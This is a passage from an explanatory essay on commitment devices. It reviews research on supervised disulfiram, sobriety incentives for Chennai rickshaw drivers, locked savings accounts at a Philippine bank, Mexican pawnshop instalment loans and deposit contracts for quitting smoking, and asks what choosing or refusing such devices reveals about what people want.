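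No group did clearly better. In the full-dose group, 18.8% of the men stayed abstinent all year, compared with 19.3% of the other two groups combined. This result is awkward for Skinner and colleagues, because the men on the vitamin had no reason to fear a drink, yet disulfiram still showed no advantage. They attribute this to the fact that only 20% of the 577 men who completed the trial took their tablets as agreed. Among men who drank during the year but otherwise cooperated with the trial, those on disulfiram reported fewer drinking days. The trial is good evidence that giving men disulfiram to take at home does not make them abstinent, but much weaker evidence about how it affects people who take it.

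### Supervised doses

Disulfiram's advantage is largest when a relative, friend or member of the clinic's staff watches the patient take it. This fits the idea that the drug works if people take it, but supervision also gives the patient daily attention, which may help on its own. To check this, Skinner and colleagues looked at ten trials in which the comparison group also took their tablets under supervision, and disulfiram did better in eight.

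Much of the improvement in patients taking disulfiram may come from something other than the drug. In *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism* (1992), Chick and colleagues gave 126 outpatients either disulfiram or vitamin C for six months and had each patient name somebody to supervise the tablets. Abstinent days increased by an average of 100 on disulfiram and 69 on vitamin C. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from supervision, outpatient treatment, or the recovery that often follows a bad period. The remaining 31 days are a more believable estimate of the drug's effect than most, because the assessor who judged how much patients drank did not know which tablets they were taking.

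Many of the other trials are weak. Six of the 22 met none of the six quality criteria that Skinner and colleagues applied, and no trial met more than four. The pattern of results also suggested that some unfavourable trials had never been published, and adjusting for this reduced the overall advantage from 0.58 to 0.47. De Sousa and co-workers in India ran five of the supervised trials, in which 79% to 90% of patients on disulfiram avoided relapse, compared with 42% to 56% on other drugs. Other groups need to confirm results this good.

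NICE, which issues treatment guidance for England, ranks disulfiram lower than Skinner and colleagues do. In *Information for the public*, it tells patients that acamprosate and naltrexone are more effective than other medicines and should be tried first. It presents disulfiram, alongside psychological treatment, as an option for people whom neither drug suits. NICE's *Update information* lists only minor changes to the guideline in March 2025 and April 2026. Skinner and colleagues found that disulfiram outperformed naltrexone by 0.77 and acamprosate by 0.76 in open-label trials.

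Part of the disagreement may come from which trials a reviewer accepts. *Pharmacotherapy for Alcohol Craving Reduction*, a 2026 review, includes only double-blind trials that measured craving. This excludes the open-label trials in which disulfiram does well, and disulfiram doesn't mainly act on craving. Naltrexone is a little closer to the imaginary pill that would end the urge to bet, because it makes drinking less rewarding, while disulfiram leaves the reward unchanged and adds a punishment. Asking for naltrexone would therefore be better evidence that someone wants to be free of the desire, except that patients usually take whatever their doctor offers first.

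### A choice that comes round again

Someone on disulfiram usually has to choose every day to take it, so her record contains many more choices than that of the man on the gambling register, who signed once for six months.

When Ulrichsen and colleagues recruited for a trial comparing disulfiram with no disulfiram, only 39 people joined and 158 refused, 63 of them because they wanted disulfiram and would not risk missing out on it. These 63 refusals are good evidence of demand for a commitment device. They also mean that the trial, which found no benefit, lost many of the people who most wanted the drug. Another review, *Pharmacoprophylaxis of alcohol dependence*, lists high motivation, a stable social life and age over 40 among the traits that predict a good outcome on disulfiram, but people with these traits might have done fairly well without it.

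Stopping the pills is harder to interpret. Disulfiram's effect lasts for days, so someone who wants to drink safely on Thursday has to stop taking it well before then. The delay is like the wait before British banks lift a gambling block, and deliberately waiting it out is better evidence of wanting to drink than accepting a glass at a party.

But people also stop taking disulfiram without planning to drink. Skinner and colleagues found 40% more side effects and other adverse events on disulfiram than in comparison groups. Trips to the clinic take time, and a daily tablet may be an unwelcome reminder of being an alcoholic. These burdens come immediately, whereas the benefit comes later. At breakfast, she values preventing the evening's drinking at 2, so she would skip the pill if the burden of taking it exceeded 2, even though she does not want to drink.

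The drug's long action also makes the tablets easy to put off. If she misses today's tablet, yesterday's still protects her tonight. If she is naive about her present bias, she will expect to take the next one tomorrow, and may think the same each day until the protection has gone. She then faces an evening's drinking worth +1, and the drug no longer deters her. Her pill record would look the same as if she had decided to start drinking again.

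Fuller's trial gives reason not to read too much into missed tablets. The 20% of men who took theirs as agreed came from all three groups, including the one given only a vitamin, and skipping a vitamin does not make it safer to drink. Most men also missed tablets that had no effect on drinking, or that they only believed would make them ill if they drank, so much of the non-adherence in the disulfiram group may have been ordinary forgetfulness or lack of interest.

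Schallenberg and colleagues reviewed all 45 patients whom the Dresden clinic had treated with disulfiram between 2011 and 2023. These were severe cases, with an average of about 12 earlier withdrawal treatments. Staff watched the patients take the drug, tested their breath before each dose, and offered psychotherapy alongside it. Half the patients stayed abstinent for at least a year, while the paper gives the usual first-year relapse rate as 40% to 60%. Without a comparison group, the result could reflect either a good treatment for unusually ill patients or a group of unusually determined people.

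Eight of the 45 patients never drank during treatment. About 20 of the other 37 relapsed by stopping the drug on their own. Only 13 patients had a recorded reaction to alcohol, so most of those who drank apparently did not become ill. This would be expected if they usually stopped the drug first, though a dose can also be too weak for a particular patient. The pill mostly prevented drinking while patients took it, but they often chose to stop taking it.

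Patients who take the drug three times a week face fewer of these choices. Schallenberg and colleagues suggest that their patients had to choose abstinence only three times a week, whereas those in another German study had to choose it every day. Fewer decisions might mean fewer lapses, but the two studies also differed in other ways. The clinic also let people come back after drinking. About a quarter of those who drank dropped out after the first time, but the rest stayed in treatment for another 22 months on average. Patients who return after a relapse are choosing again to be bound, which weakens the case for treating the relapse as their considered view. The records don't show whether the quarter who left had changed their minds or were ashamed.

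People who reported craving during treatment did not relapse noticeably sooner than people who did not. The clinic did not measure craving in a standard way, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the finding holds, disulfiram keeps people from acting on the desire to drink but does not remove the desire. That would help both Frankfurt's unwilling addict and a willing addict who has to stay sober until his liver tests improve.

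### Whose wish the pill carries

When another person supervises the dose, perfect adherence may reflect that person's determination more than the patient's. Chick's patients named their own supervisors, which is itself a commitment device because it makes skipping a tablet later embarrassing. But a patient might also name a supervisor because her husband has threatened to leave, just as a gambler might register for self-exclusion to satisfy his wife.

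Brewer studied how some patients evade or sabotage supervised doses. Evading a dose is stronger evidence that a patient doesn't want the drug than forgetting a tablet at home, because it takes effort and deception. Even so, the patient might be resisting the supervision, or the marriage, more than the drug.

A clinic can also make disulfiram a condition of care. According to Brewer and Streel, Sereny and colleagues did this for outpatients after two failures, and most accepted it. The patients' acceptance shows that they preferred treatment with disulfiram to no treatment at that clinic, but not that they would have chosen the drug if the clinic had offered to continue treatment without it.

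Courts go further, since refusing disulfiram may mean jail. Brewer and Streel describe good results from the 1960s and 1970s among repeat drink-related offenders, including one programme in which such offending fell thirteenfold. The practice seems to have remained rare, at least among US veterans. *Use of court-ordered supervised disulfiram therapy at DVA medical centers* (2005) reports a telephone survey of veterans' clinics in which 95% used court-ordered disulfiram never or rarely.

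Courts can get people to stay sober without any drug. Under South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme, repeat drink-drivers take a breath test at a police station every morning and evening, and anyone who fails spends the night in jail. Brewer and Streel quote figures showing that over 99% of tests are negative and that 53% of participants never fail one. They did not choose the programme, so their sobriety, like reduced gambling under an imposed exclusion, is not evidence that they wanted to be sober. But it does show that many people with serious alcohol problems respond to a small, quick and certain penalty. This affects how to interpret sobriety under a penalty people have chosen, because the penalty would probably have worked on them either way.

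### Paying for the condition

Taking disulfiram may be only a small burden for a patient, so accepting it does not show how much she would give up to be bound. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, measured this in money. He recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who said they drank between about three and nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks in 2014, they came to a study office every evening except Sunday, at any time between six and ten, took a breath test and collected a payment. They earned about Rs 300 ($5) a day from their work.

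Schilbach randomly assigned the men to three groups. For the first four days, everyone received Rs 90 per visit. After that, the control group still received Rs 90 whether or not they had been drinking. The incentive group received Rs 60 if the breath test detected any alcohol and Rs 120 if it did not. The choice group tried the same incentives for three days and then chose, for each of the next two weeks, between keeping them and taking a fixed payment. They made this choice for three different fixed amounts, and the researchers applied one of the three answers, picked at random.

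| Fixed payment on offer | Share who chose the sobriety incentives, first round | What choosing the incentives meant for a day's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 90 | 60% | Rs 30 more if sober, Rs 30 less if not |
| Rs 120 | 47% | The same if sober, Rs 60 less if not |
| Rs 150 | 31% | Rs 30 less if sober, Rs 90 less if not |

The first row proves little, because a man who expected to be sober more than half the time would earn more by choosing the incentives, even if he didn't change his drinking. In the second row, the incentives could never pay more than the fixed sum. About half the men chose them anyway, and about a third still chose them when doing so was certain to lose them money. Those men were willing to give up at least 10% of a day's earnings, and 30% on any day they arrived with alcohol on their breath. A man who was sober on three of the six days would have lost Rs 360 over the week,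 more than a day's income.

Most of the men never had to pay this. The researchers implemented the choice involving Rs 90 nine times out of ten, to keep average pay similar across groups. The men did not know the odds, only that any answer might count, so their answers are still good evidence of what they were prepared to pay.

Willingness to pay on this scale is unusual. In one laboratory study that Schilbach cites, 59% of students accepted a free restriction on their later choices, but only 9% would pay 25 cents for it. He suggests that long experience of heavy drinking had made the drivers realistic about their self-control. They also knew the incentives from having tried them.

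Valuation noise could explain some of the choices, especially as about half the men took the incentives in the second row, the same share that would accept a worthless free block if they chose at random. But anyone who expected to drink would lose money by taking these incentives, and the choices followed a pattern that random error would not produce. Men who expected more sober days were more likely to choose the incentives, as were men who were sober when they chose. A man with the control group's average blood alcohol level, 0.09%, was about ten percentage points less likely than a sober man to prefer the incentives to Rs 120. Drinking may have changed what he wanted at that moment, or the men who had been drinking may have been those on whom the incentives did not work.

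Schilbach could not rule out that some men chose the incentives to please the researchers. But the stakes were high for them, and they made the choice three times over two weeks. By then they knew that nobody would punish them for arriving drunk, yet the share choosing the incentives did not fall. Repeating the choice also gave them time to notice if they had misunderstood it.

### Sober until the evening

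The incentives affected the timing of the men's drinking much more than the amount. Men in the control group arrived sober on 39% of days, counting missed visits as not sober, and the incentives raised this share by 13 percentage points. Men offered incentives had about one drink fewer before their visit, from a base of three. Over the whole day, they reported only 0.3 fewer drinks, from a base of 5.65, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Many had moved their drinking to later in the evening.

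Drinking after the visit did not breach the condition, which covered only the hours before it. Despite their choices, the men wanted to drink on most evenings. Those choices could reflect a wish to stay sober only during the working day, or a wish to drink less overall that the incentives failed to fulfil. Many of the men told the researchers that they strongly wanted to cut down, which favours the second explanation, and some may have overestimated how much the incentives would help them.

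On average, however, the men predicted their sobriety under the incentives fairly well. The choice group also stayed sober about as often as the incentive group, even though about a third of it had turned down the incentives. The men who chose the incentives must therefore have responded to them more strongly than average, which suggests that many knew whether the incentives would help them.

The clearest gain was in saving. Every man could put up to Rs 200 a day into a box at the office and would receive a bonus of 10% or 20% on his final balance. After adjusting for differences in study payments, men offered sobriety incentives saved about Rs 12 a day more than the control group's Rs 20. They did not earn significantly more, and they spent only about Rs 9 a day less on alcohol. Schilbach estimates that having extra money explains less than a third of the additional saving. He attributes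 most of the rest to the men making financial decisions while sober.

On this view, alcohol lowers β, so a man cares less about next month when drunk than when sober. That makes his evening choices harder to treat as a fair sample of what he wants, because drinking changes how he weighs everything else.

The experiment also tested this idea by preventing half the men, chosen at random, from withdrawing their savings until the study ended. The lock and the sobriety incentives each increased saving on their own, but men with both saved no more than men with only one. If the incentives had raised savings only by leaving the men more cash to put away, the lock should still have helped to keep it there. The result is consistent with sobriety having already supplied some of the self-control that the lock was meant to replace, but the estimate is imprecise and chance could explain it (p = 0.18).

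## Savings accounts that lock money away

Schilbach randomly chose which of the Chennai drivers could not withdraw their savings until the study ended. Some banks let customers choose to lock up their savings in this way. Customers who did so at one Philippine bank earned no extra interest.

### How the accounts bind

A bank can lock an account until a date or until the balance reaches a target. With a date, the saver gets her money back on schedule even if she has added nothing since opening the account. A target is the stronger device because she gets nothing until she has saved the full amount, though she could still borrow the missing sum from a friend, deposit it and immediately withdraw everything. Some accounts use both. First Valley Bank in the Philippines let savers set a target of at least 2,000 pesos (about $50) and a date three to 24 months away, according to *Sensitivity to Interest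 Rates and Account Ownership Requirements* from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty.

A lock prevents withdrawals but doesn't make people deposit. Depositing means giving up money now for a later benefit, so people with present bias tend to put it off. Instalment plans address this by fixing the dates and amounts of deposits and fining savers who miss them. Christmas Clubs, popular in the United States in the early twentieth century, combined a deposit schedule with limits on withdrawals. Other accounts allow early withdrawals for a charge, and a larger charge makes the commitment stronger.

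The simplest device is a lockbox with a coin slot. The bank keeps the key, so the saver has to take the box there to empty it. She could easily break it open, so the barrier is mostly psychological, but the box lets her set aside small sums on days when a trip to the bank isn't worth the trouble.

### The Green Bank trial

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a locked account at the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao. Its clients were the people who had answered the questions about 200 pesos now or 250 in a month. The researchers randomly assigned 4,001 clients to three groups. Half were to be offered the account, a quarter were to be visited and encouraged to save, and the bank would leave the rest alone. The results cover the 1,777 clients whom interviewers found and surveyed. The encouragement visit followed the same script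 as the offer, including a written savings goal, but stopped before mentioning the account. Comparing these two groups therefore separates the effect of the account from the effect of the visit.

The account paid 4% a year, the same as an ordinary one. Clients chose a date or a target amount and could not change it. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and required documents for each. Nearly half the savers were saving for a celebration such as Christmas, a birthday or the local fiesta, and a fifth for education. Most wanted to buy one large thing instead of many small ones, not to spend less over their lives. Families who fail to save enough for the fiesta often borrow from moneylenders at high interest to pay for it.

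Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. Of these, 140 chose a date and 62 chose a target, and 167 also paid a small fee for a lockbox. Only two signed up for automatic transfers from another account, although the bank's focus groups had shown demand for them. Many clients said they did not use their other accounts regularly enough for transfers to be useful.

After a year, clients assigned to the offer had added on average 411 pesos ($8) more to their bank savings than clients the bank had left alone, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The gain equals 82% of their starting savings, but little more than one day's income for the median household in the sample. Compared with clients who had only the encouragement visit, the gain was 288 pesos, which could be chance. These averages depend heavily on a few large balances, so the share of clients who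 increased their savings is a steadier measure. Clients in the offer group were 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings than those left alone, and about 6 points more likely than those who had only the visit. Both differences are statistically significant.

Most of the gain came from a minority of the savers. Half the accounts never grew beyond the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that a third of the account holders made regular deposits, and that the account helped about 10% of the people offered it to save more. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients were partly naive, recognizing that a lock would help them but not foreseeing that they would fail to make the deposits.

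### Who accepted, and who stayed

If people open locked accounts because of present bias, those who are impatient about today but patient about next year should be more likely to open one. Women whose answers showed this pattern were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account than other women. Among men the difference was 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The survey answers may overstate present bias. While 28% of clients were more patient about the distant choice, 20% were more patient about the near one, which present bias cannot explain. Ashraf and colleagues treat this second pattern as mostly noise. If people make random errors in both directions equally often, many of the apparently present-biased answers may be errors too. In the researchers' favour, only the present-biased answers predicted who opened an account, which random errors should not do. But the evidence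 is thin, because the link appeared only among women and only for questions about money, not for the same questions about rice and ice cream.

Savers' behavior when the lock opened looks like stronger support. By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date had matured, and in 109 cases the saver left the money in place. But half of all the accounts held only $2, which is hardly worth a trip to the bank, and some of these savers may resemble the Czech gamblers who stay on the register by doing nothing. Six clients reached a savings target, and all six moved their savings into a new locked account. Some had as much as 10,000 pesos, enough for a time deposit paying 4.5% or more. These clients had already experienced the lock and gave up interest to keep it, though only 50 to 80 pesos a year at those rates.

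*Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), a follow-up, found that the increase in savings had shrunk from 81% to 33% after two and a half years and was no longer statistically significant, although the original 2006 paper had called it a lasting change. The first year's increase had not simply come from money people moved out of other savings. A falling balance is not necessarily a failure, since someone saving for a fiesta is supposed to spend the money. But if people had learned to save by using the account, they should have replaced what they spent with new savings.

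### Keeping money from the family

A woman may lock up her savings because her husband or relatives may ask for the money, not because she is tempted to spend it. With an ordinary account she has to refuse them, but with a locked one she can truthfully say that the bank won't release it. Bryan and colleagues exclude arrangements aimed at a spouse or neighbours from their definition of a commitment device, but they consider the evidence of demand for such arrangements in developing countries strong. They also point out that both motives predict the same behaviour, which is accepting a lock.

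A woman may lock up her savings to guard against her own impulses or to keep the money from her husband. In the second case she has no conflict with herself, and she would be glad to have the money within reach if he were away. For a value learner, the difference would matter most when she asks for an early withdrawal, because the request may be one of those impulses in the first case and really her husband's in the second.

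Some evidence comes from rotating savings groups, whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the pot. Ashraf and colleagues cite work by Anderson and Baland, who found that married women were much more likely than others to join. Membership was highest among women who earned a middling share of household income. Anderson and Baland argue that women use the groups to force the household to save when the husband would rather spend now.

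At the Green Bank, married women were no more likely than single women to open a locked account, and may have been less likely. This is weak evidence against the family motive, because the wife already holds the money in 84% of households in the region, and most single women live with relatives who might also ask for some.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2010), in *Female Empowerment*, looked for clients' motives in what happened after the bank offered them the account. The account was in one person's name, only that person could withdraw the money, and the bank's marketers insisted that the client alone set the goal. A year later, the researchers asked who in the household decided on nine matters, from shopping at the market to the number of children. Married women who had been offered the account had more say than those the bank had not contacted, by 0.14 or 0.25 standard deviations depending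 on how the researchers combined the answers. Most of the gain went to women who had started with the least say, and married men gained nothing. Households also shifted their purchases towards goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances.

The account may be only partly responsible for the effect on women's influence at home. Between the two surveys, married women's average score on one of the researchers' two indices fell in all three groups. Compared with women the bank had left alone, it fell by 0.073 less in the offer group and by 0.071 less in the group that had only the encouragement visit. On the researchers' other measures, the offer did better than the visit. Even a clear effect wouldn't show why women opened the account, because somebody who signed up to curb her own spending could gain influence at home as a by-product. *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* also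 reports that women whose first answers suggested present bias were more likely, after the offer, to describe themselves as disciplined savers, which fits a self-control motive better.

A researcher could separate the motives by offering accounts that serve only one of them. A secret account that the holder can empty at any time protects her savings from relatives but not from her own impulses. A locked account in both spouses' names helps her control her spending, but gives her husband a claim to the money when it opens. A woman who prefers the secret account is probably hiding money, while one who prefers the locked joint account probably wants help with self-control. Studying people who live alone would also help, since nobody at home can ask them for money, but only 34 of the Green Bank clients in the take-up analysis had no other adult in the household, too few to support a conclusion.

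### Strict penalties and weak ones

Beshears and colleagues (2020), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, gave people a sum of money to divide between a freely accessible account and a restricted one. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put more into the restricted account the higher its penalty for early withdrawal, and the most when it banned early withdrawal. Somebody without present bias gains nothing from a penalty and may lose from it, so this is good evidence that some participants wanted the restriction for its own sake. When the restricted account paid more interest, a stricter penalty no longer attracted more money. The higher rate probably drew in people who wanted the interest and saw the penalty as a drawback, offsetting those who welcomed it.

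These participants chose among penalties that the researchers had set. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John instead offered low-income clients in the Philippines an instalment account in which they chose both a savings plan and the penalty for failing to keep to it. Of those who took the account, 55% defaulted and paid the penalty. John's preferred explanation is that they had chosen penalties too weak to change their behaviour.

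Suppose that an instalment costs a saver 6 on the day and is worth 10 later, and that her β is 0.5. A week ahead, its net value to her is 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, so she wants to make it. On the day, its net value is 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she skips it. As in the gambler's contract, a fine that she pays later will get her to make the instalment only if the fine is above 2. But if she believes that her β is 0.55, she expects a fine of 1 to be enough and may well choose it.

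| Fine for missing the instalment | What she does on the day | What the outcome is worth to her a week ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Skips it | 0 |
| 1 | Skips it and owes the fine | −0.5 |
| 1.9 | Skips it and owes the fine | −0.95 |
| 2.1 | Pays in | +2 |

A weak penalty leaves her worse off than no penalty, because she behaves as she would have without it and also pays the fine. Raising the fine makes her worse off until it passes 2, when she starts to save, so the worst fine she could choose is one just below 2. Bryan and colleagues note that, in the same way, their runner could walk anyway and lose her $1,000.

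Somebody who defaults on a savings plan with a penalty may have wanted to save all along and misjudged how much pressure she would need. She may also have fallen ill or lost her income, in which case a bigger penalty would only have cost her more. A person may sensibly choose a small penalty because she expects some bad months, or she may choose one out of overconfidence, and the bank's records of the plan, the penalty and the default would look the same either way. At the Green Bank a similar share of clients failed to follow through, but they paid no fine, so most of them lost only the use of $2.

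### Borrowers who refuse a schedule that would save them money

People can be worse off for accepting a commitment device or for declining one. Those who decline are hard to study because researchers seldom see how the device would have affected them. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) found a way to study these people at six pawnshop branches in Mexico City.

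A borrower hands over gold jewellery and gets 70% of its value in cash, at 7% interest a month. She can pay whenever she likes, and she gets the jewellery back if she repays in full within 105 days. If she neither repays in full nor renews the loan by then, she loses the jewellery and everything she has paid. The researchers designed an alternative with three equal monthly instalments and a late fee of 2% of the missed payment. They kept the fee small because a large one might hurt borrowers who made only some payments on time. Each day a computer randomly chose whether a branch would offer only the flexible loan, only the instalment loan, or a choice of the two.

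| What the branch offered that day | Borrowers on instalments | Loans ending in the loss of the jewellery | Average cost to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible loan only | None | 44% | 942 pesos |
| Instalment loan only | All | 36% | 759 pesos |
| A choice | 11% | 40% | about 930 pesos |

Instalments saved borrowers an average of 183 pesos when the branch imposed them, but only 12 pesos when it offered a choice, because 89% turned them down. If instalments work equally well whether or not a borrower chooses them, the average refuser would have saved 192 pesos with them (the 171-peso gap divided by 0.89), at least as much as the average borrower. So few people chose instalments that the researchers could not tell how much the choosers gained.

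The researchers favour overconfidence as the explanation. Before they saw a contract, borrowers put their chance of recovering the jewellery at 92% on average, but only 54% of those with the flexible loan recovered it. Of those surveyed, 72% said they were certain to recover it, yet 42% of these borrowers lost it with flexible loans. Among borrowers who refused instalments, those who had been certain would have saved 216 pesos by accepting them, compared with 46 for the others, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.12). Impatience seems an unlikely reason to refuse, because a borrower would need to discount the future at more than 1,000% a year for the flexible loan to be worth its extra cost. Neither certainty nor survey answers suggesting present bias predicted who chose instalments.

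Many refusers may still have known what they wanted. Borrowers who had been required to pay in instalments were no more likely to choose them later, which counts against the idea that people refuse only because the contract is unfamiliar. The savings also shrink to 107 pesos if the borrower has to take out another loan at the same rate to pay early. DiTraglia and colleagues stress that lower costs do not necessarily make borrowers better off, since deadlines can cause stress and some borrowers may badly need the cash sooner. Borrowers whose behaviour the schedule does not change may pay late fees for no benefit.

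The researchers also tried a soft commitment. On some days borrowers could promise in writing to pay monthly, with no fee for breaking the promise, and 33% agreed. The promise had no measurable effect on their costs, even on days when it was compulsory. The 2% fee did change behaviour, although it was about the cost of a trip to the branch and borrowers owed it only if they recovered their jewellery. Under the β calculation, such a small, delayed fee should have very little effect. The researchers can only guess why it had a large one. Borrowers may be ashamed when an official penalises them, or may treat the schedule as an instruction.

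People usually turn down commitment devices that carry a penalty. DiTraglia and colleagues cite a list of 14 trials of such devices, in which take-up ranged from 11% to 73% and averaged 22%. Outside their experiment, pawnshop customers in Mexico City did not have the choice, because no lender there offered instalments. Lenders had little reason to offer them, since a typical loan earned them 43% of its value if the borrower defaulted and 22.5% if she repaid on the last day.

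## Commitment contracts for smoking and exercise

A commitment contract offers only a penalty, unlike the Mexican pawnshop loans, where the late fee came with money the borrower wanted anyway. Someone names a goal, such as giving up cigarettes by June, and stakes money on reaching it. She gets the money back if she succeeds and loses it if she fails. Because she can't make money from the contract, signing it looks like good evidence that she wants the pressure itself.

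Two companies sell such contracts online. stickK lets people stake money on goals they choose. Beeminder users track a number, such as kilometres run, and pay if they fall behind the path they have set. Most of the evidence, though, comes from trials in which a bank, a clinic or a team of economists offered the contracts.

### Staking savings on a urine test

In 2006 and 2007, employees of the Green Bank of Caraga, which had earlier tested the locked savings accounts, recruited 2,000 smokers by asking passers-by in two towns on Mindanao whether they smoked (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*). All of them received a leaflet on the dangers of smoking and how to quit. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a contract called CARES. Another 603 could pick a pocket-sized picture to carry, such as one of a blackened lung, and the remaining 616 received only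 the leaflet.

A smoker who signed the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add to it for six months. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. A bank employee collected deposits from most clients every week. Clients who passed a urine test at the end of the six months got all their money back. The test checked for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. If a client failed or did not take the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

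Of the 781 smokers, 83 signed (11%). Their balances grew to about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Signers spent 99 pesos a week on cigarettes, according to the paper's survey, so the average balance would have bought less than six weeks' cigarettes, not the six months' worth the paper reports.

A few smoke-free days could be enough to pass the six-month test, because the bank arranged the date up to four weeks ahead. The researchers therefore put more weight on a second test a year after the offer, which came with only a day or two of notice and had no deposit at stake.

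| Result for the 83 signers | Passed the surprise test at 12 months | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at six months and got the money back (29) | 14 | 15 |
| Failed at six months and lost the money (54) | 7 | 47 |

About two thirds of the signers lost their stake, and half of those who won it back were not confirmed as non-smokers six months later. Overall, 21 of the 83 signers (25%) passed the later test.

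That figure doesn't measure how much the contract helped, since people who sign may be keener to quit than people who refuse. The researchers therefore compared everyone who was offered the contract, whether or not they signed, with everyone who received only the leaflet. If people the bank could not test are counted as smokers, the offer raised the share who passed at 12 months by 3.5 percentage points, from a base of about 9%. Leaving those people out raises the estimate to 5.7 points, from a base of about 15%. These gains are large for a cheap programme, but only just distinguishable from chance. The pictures had no clear effect.

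The contract itself probably cannot account for the whole gain. An increase of 3.5 points among 781 people is about 27 extra non-smokers, but only 21 signers passed, and some of those would have quit anyway. In the largest wave of the trial, 10.7% of the people who turned the contract down passed at 12 months, compared with 8.5% of those who never heard of it. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer alone may have made quitting seem more attractive or feasible. The difference could also be due to chance.

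### Signers, refusers and a man who needed medicine

The bank's marketers asked smokers a few questions before making the offer. The answers of those who signed fit the idea that commitment devices appeal to people who want to change and know it will be hard. Among signers, 74% said they would quit within six months, compared with 48% of refusers. Signers were also more likely to say they avoided places that made them want to smoke (66% against 51%), and less likely to smell of cigarettes at the time. But all the answers together explained only about a tenth of the variation in who signed.

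Refusing the contract was weak evidence of wanting to keep smoking. About 570 of the 781 smokers said they wanted to stop someday, but only about one in eight of these signed. Some of the others presumably thought they could stop unaided, and some may have doubted that they could stop at all, in which case staking money would have been foolish. Take-up was 12% when the bank sent a collector every week and 4% when clients had to bring their deposits to a branch. The collector saved clients a trip, but some may also have wanted to avoid smelling of smoke in front of her.

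Not every signer's main aim was to stop smoking. Around a dozen had not told the marketers that they ever wanted to quit. Three years later, the researchers interviewed three clients who had passed the first test. One man, whose wife had had cancer, said he had opened the account to save for her medicine, although the bank's records list him as a smoker who put his savings at risk to stop. He did quit, but believed he would eventually have done so without the contract.

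Clients who failed had usually staked little. They had all opened their accounts with the minimum 50 pesos, and their final balances averaged 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who failed was still making deposits. Because clients built up the stake in instalments, someone who had gone back to smoking could limit the loss by making no more deposits. The small stakes may also have contributed to the relapses, as with the savers whose self-chosen fines were too small to keep them saving. Clients chose how much to deposit, so the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

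Another of the three interviewees worked in a go-go bar, where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She resisted while her savings were at risk and did not smoke for a year, but then relapsed and was smoking about 20 cigarettes a day by 2009. She tentatively planned to quit again within the year but was unsure whether she would sign another contract. Her account suggests that the penalty gave her a reason to refuse cigarettes but did not reduce her desire to smoke.

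### Money in hand and money to come

American smokers have been about as reluctant as Filipino ones to stake their own money. In a 2015 trial by Halpern and colleagues that compared deposits with rewards, 13.7% of people offered a deposit contract accepted it. A newer trial, whose report cites that figure, tried to make deposits easier to accept by letting people stake money they had not yet earned. Anderson, Horn and colleagues recruited 311 smokers at clinics in Connecticut, all covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes (*Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, 2021). About a third received the clinics' usual help. The others could also earn up to $300 over two months, $200 of it for a clean test at the end.

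One group of smokers could pledge their reward for quitting before they had earned it. If they earned it, the money would go straight into a contract on stickK, and they would lose it if they were smoking again four months later. Of these 59 people, 26 (44%) agreed. People in a second group heard about the contract only after earning the reward. Six of them had quit and could have signed, but none did.

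Present bias predicts this difference. When someone enrols, the $200 is two months away and the contract ends in six, so β discounts both alike and locking the money up seems a small sacrifice. Once she has earned it, she can spend $200 today, whereas a β of 0.5 makes the same sum in four months feel like $100. Anderson and colleagues had predicted that fewer people would sign once the money was "hot", partly for this reason and partly because people who have just quit may be overconfident.

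Six people is a very small sample, however. If each had been as likely to sign as the people who could pledge in advance, there would still have been about a 3% chance that all six refused. The two groups also faced different choices. Pledging in advance cost people nothing if they then failed to quit, and most of those who pledged never earned the money. The six who refused had already stopped smoking and may have seen no need for more pressure.

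The trial provides almost no evidence about whether the contracts worked. The researchers planned to recruit 1,500 people but got about a fifth of that number because clinic staff were too busy. At two months, the odds of having quit were 1.6 times as high among people who could earn rewards as among those receiving the usual help, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 3.7. By twelve months, only three people in the whole trial had a test confirming they weren't smoking. Karlan and Zinman worked on both this trial and the Philippine one. When the Philippine paper came out, Karlan was president of stickK and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

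Evidence is much stronger for plain rewards, which people can earn without staking anything. *Vaping cessation interventions*, a review of randomised trials, cites a Cochrane review of 33 studies with about 21,600 participants, which found with high certainty that financial incentives help people stay off cigarettes in the long term. However, a 2024 trial by Kendzor and colleagues among 320 people on low incomes found that adding rewards to counselling and medication had no significant benefit after 26 weeks. Accepting a reward for quitting also doesn't show that a person wants to be bound, because she loses nothing if she keeps smoking.

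### Eighty dollars, or eighty dollars on a condition

If signing a commitment contract shows that someone wants help with self-control, the people who sign should be those who know they lack self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019; final version 2022) with 1,248 members of a private university's gym in a large Midwestern US city. More than half the participants were students, and participants had averaged about seven visits in the previous four weeks. Each completed an online questionnaire in 2015 or 2016, and the gym's card readers then recorded their visits for four weeks.

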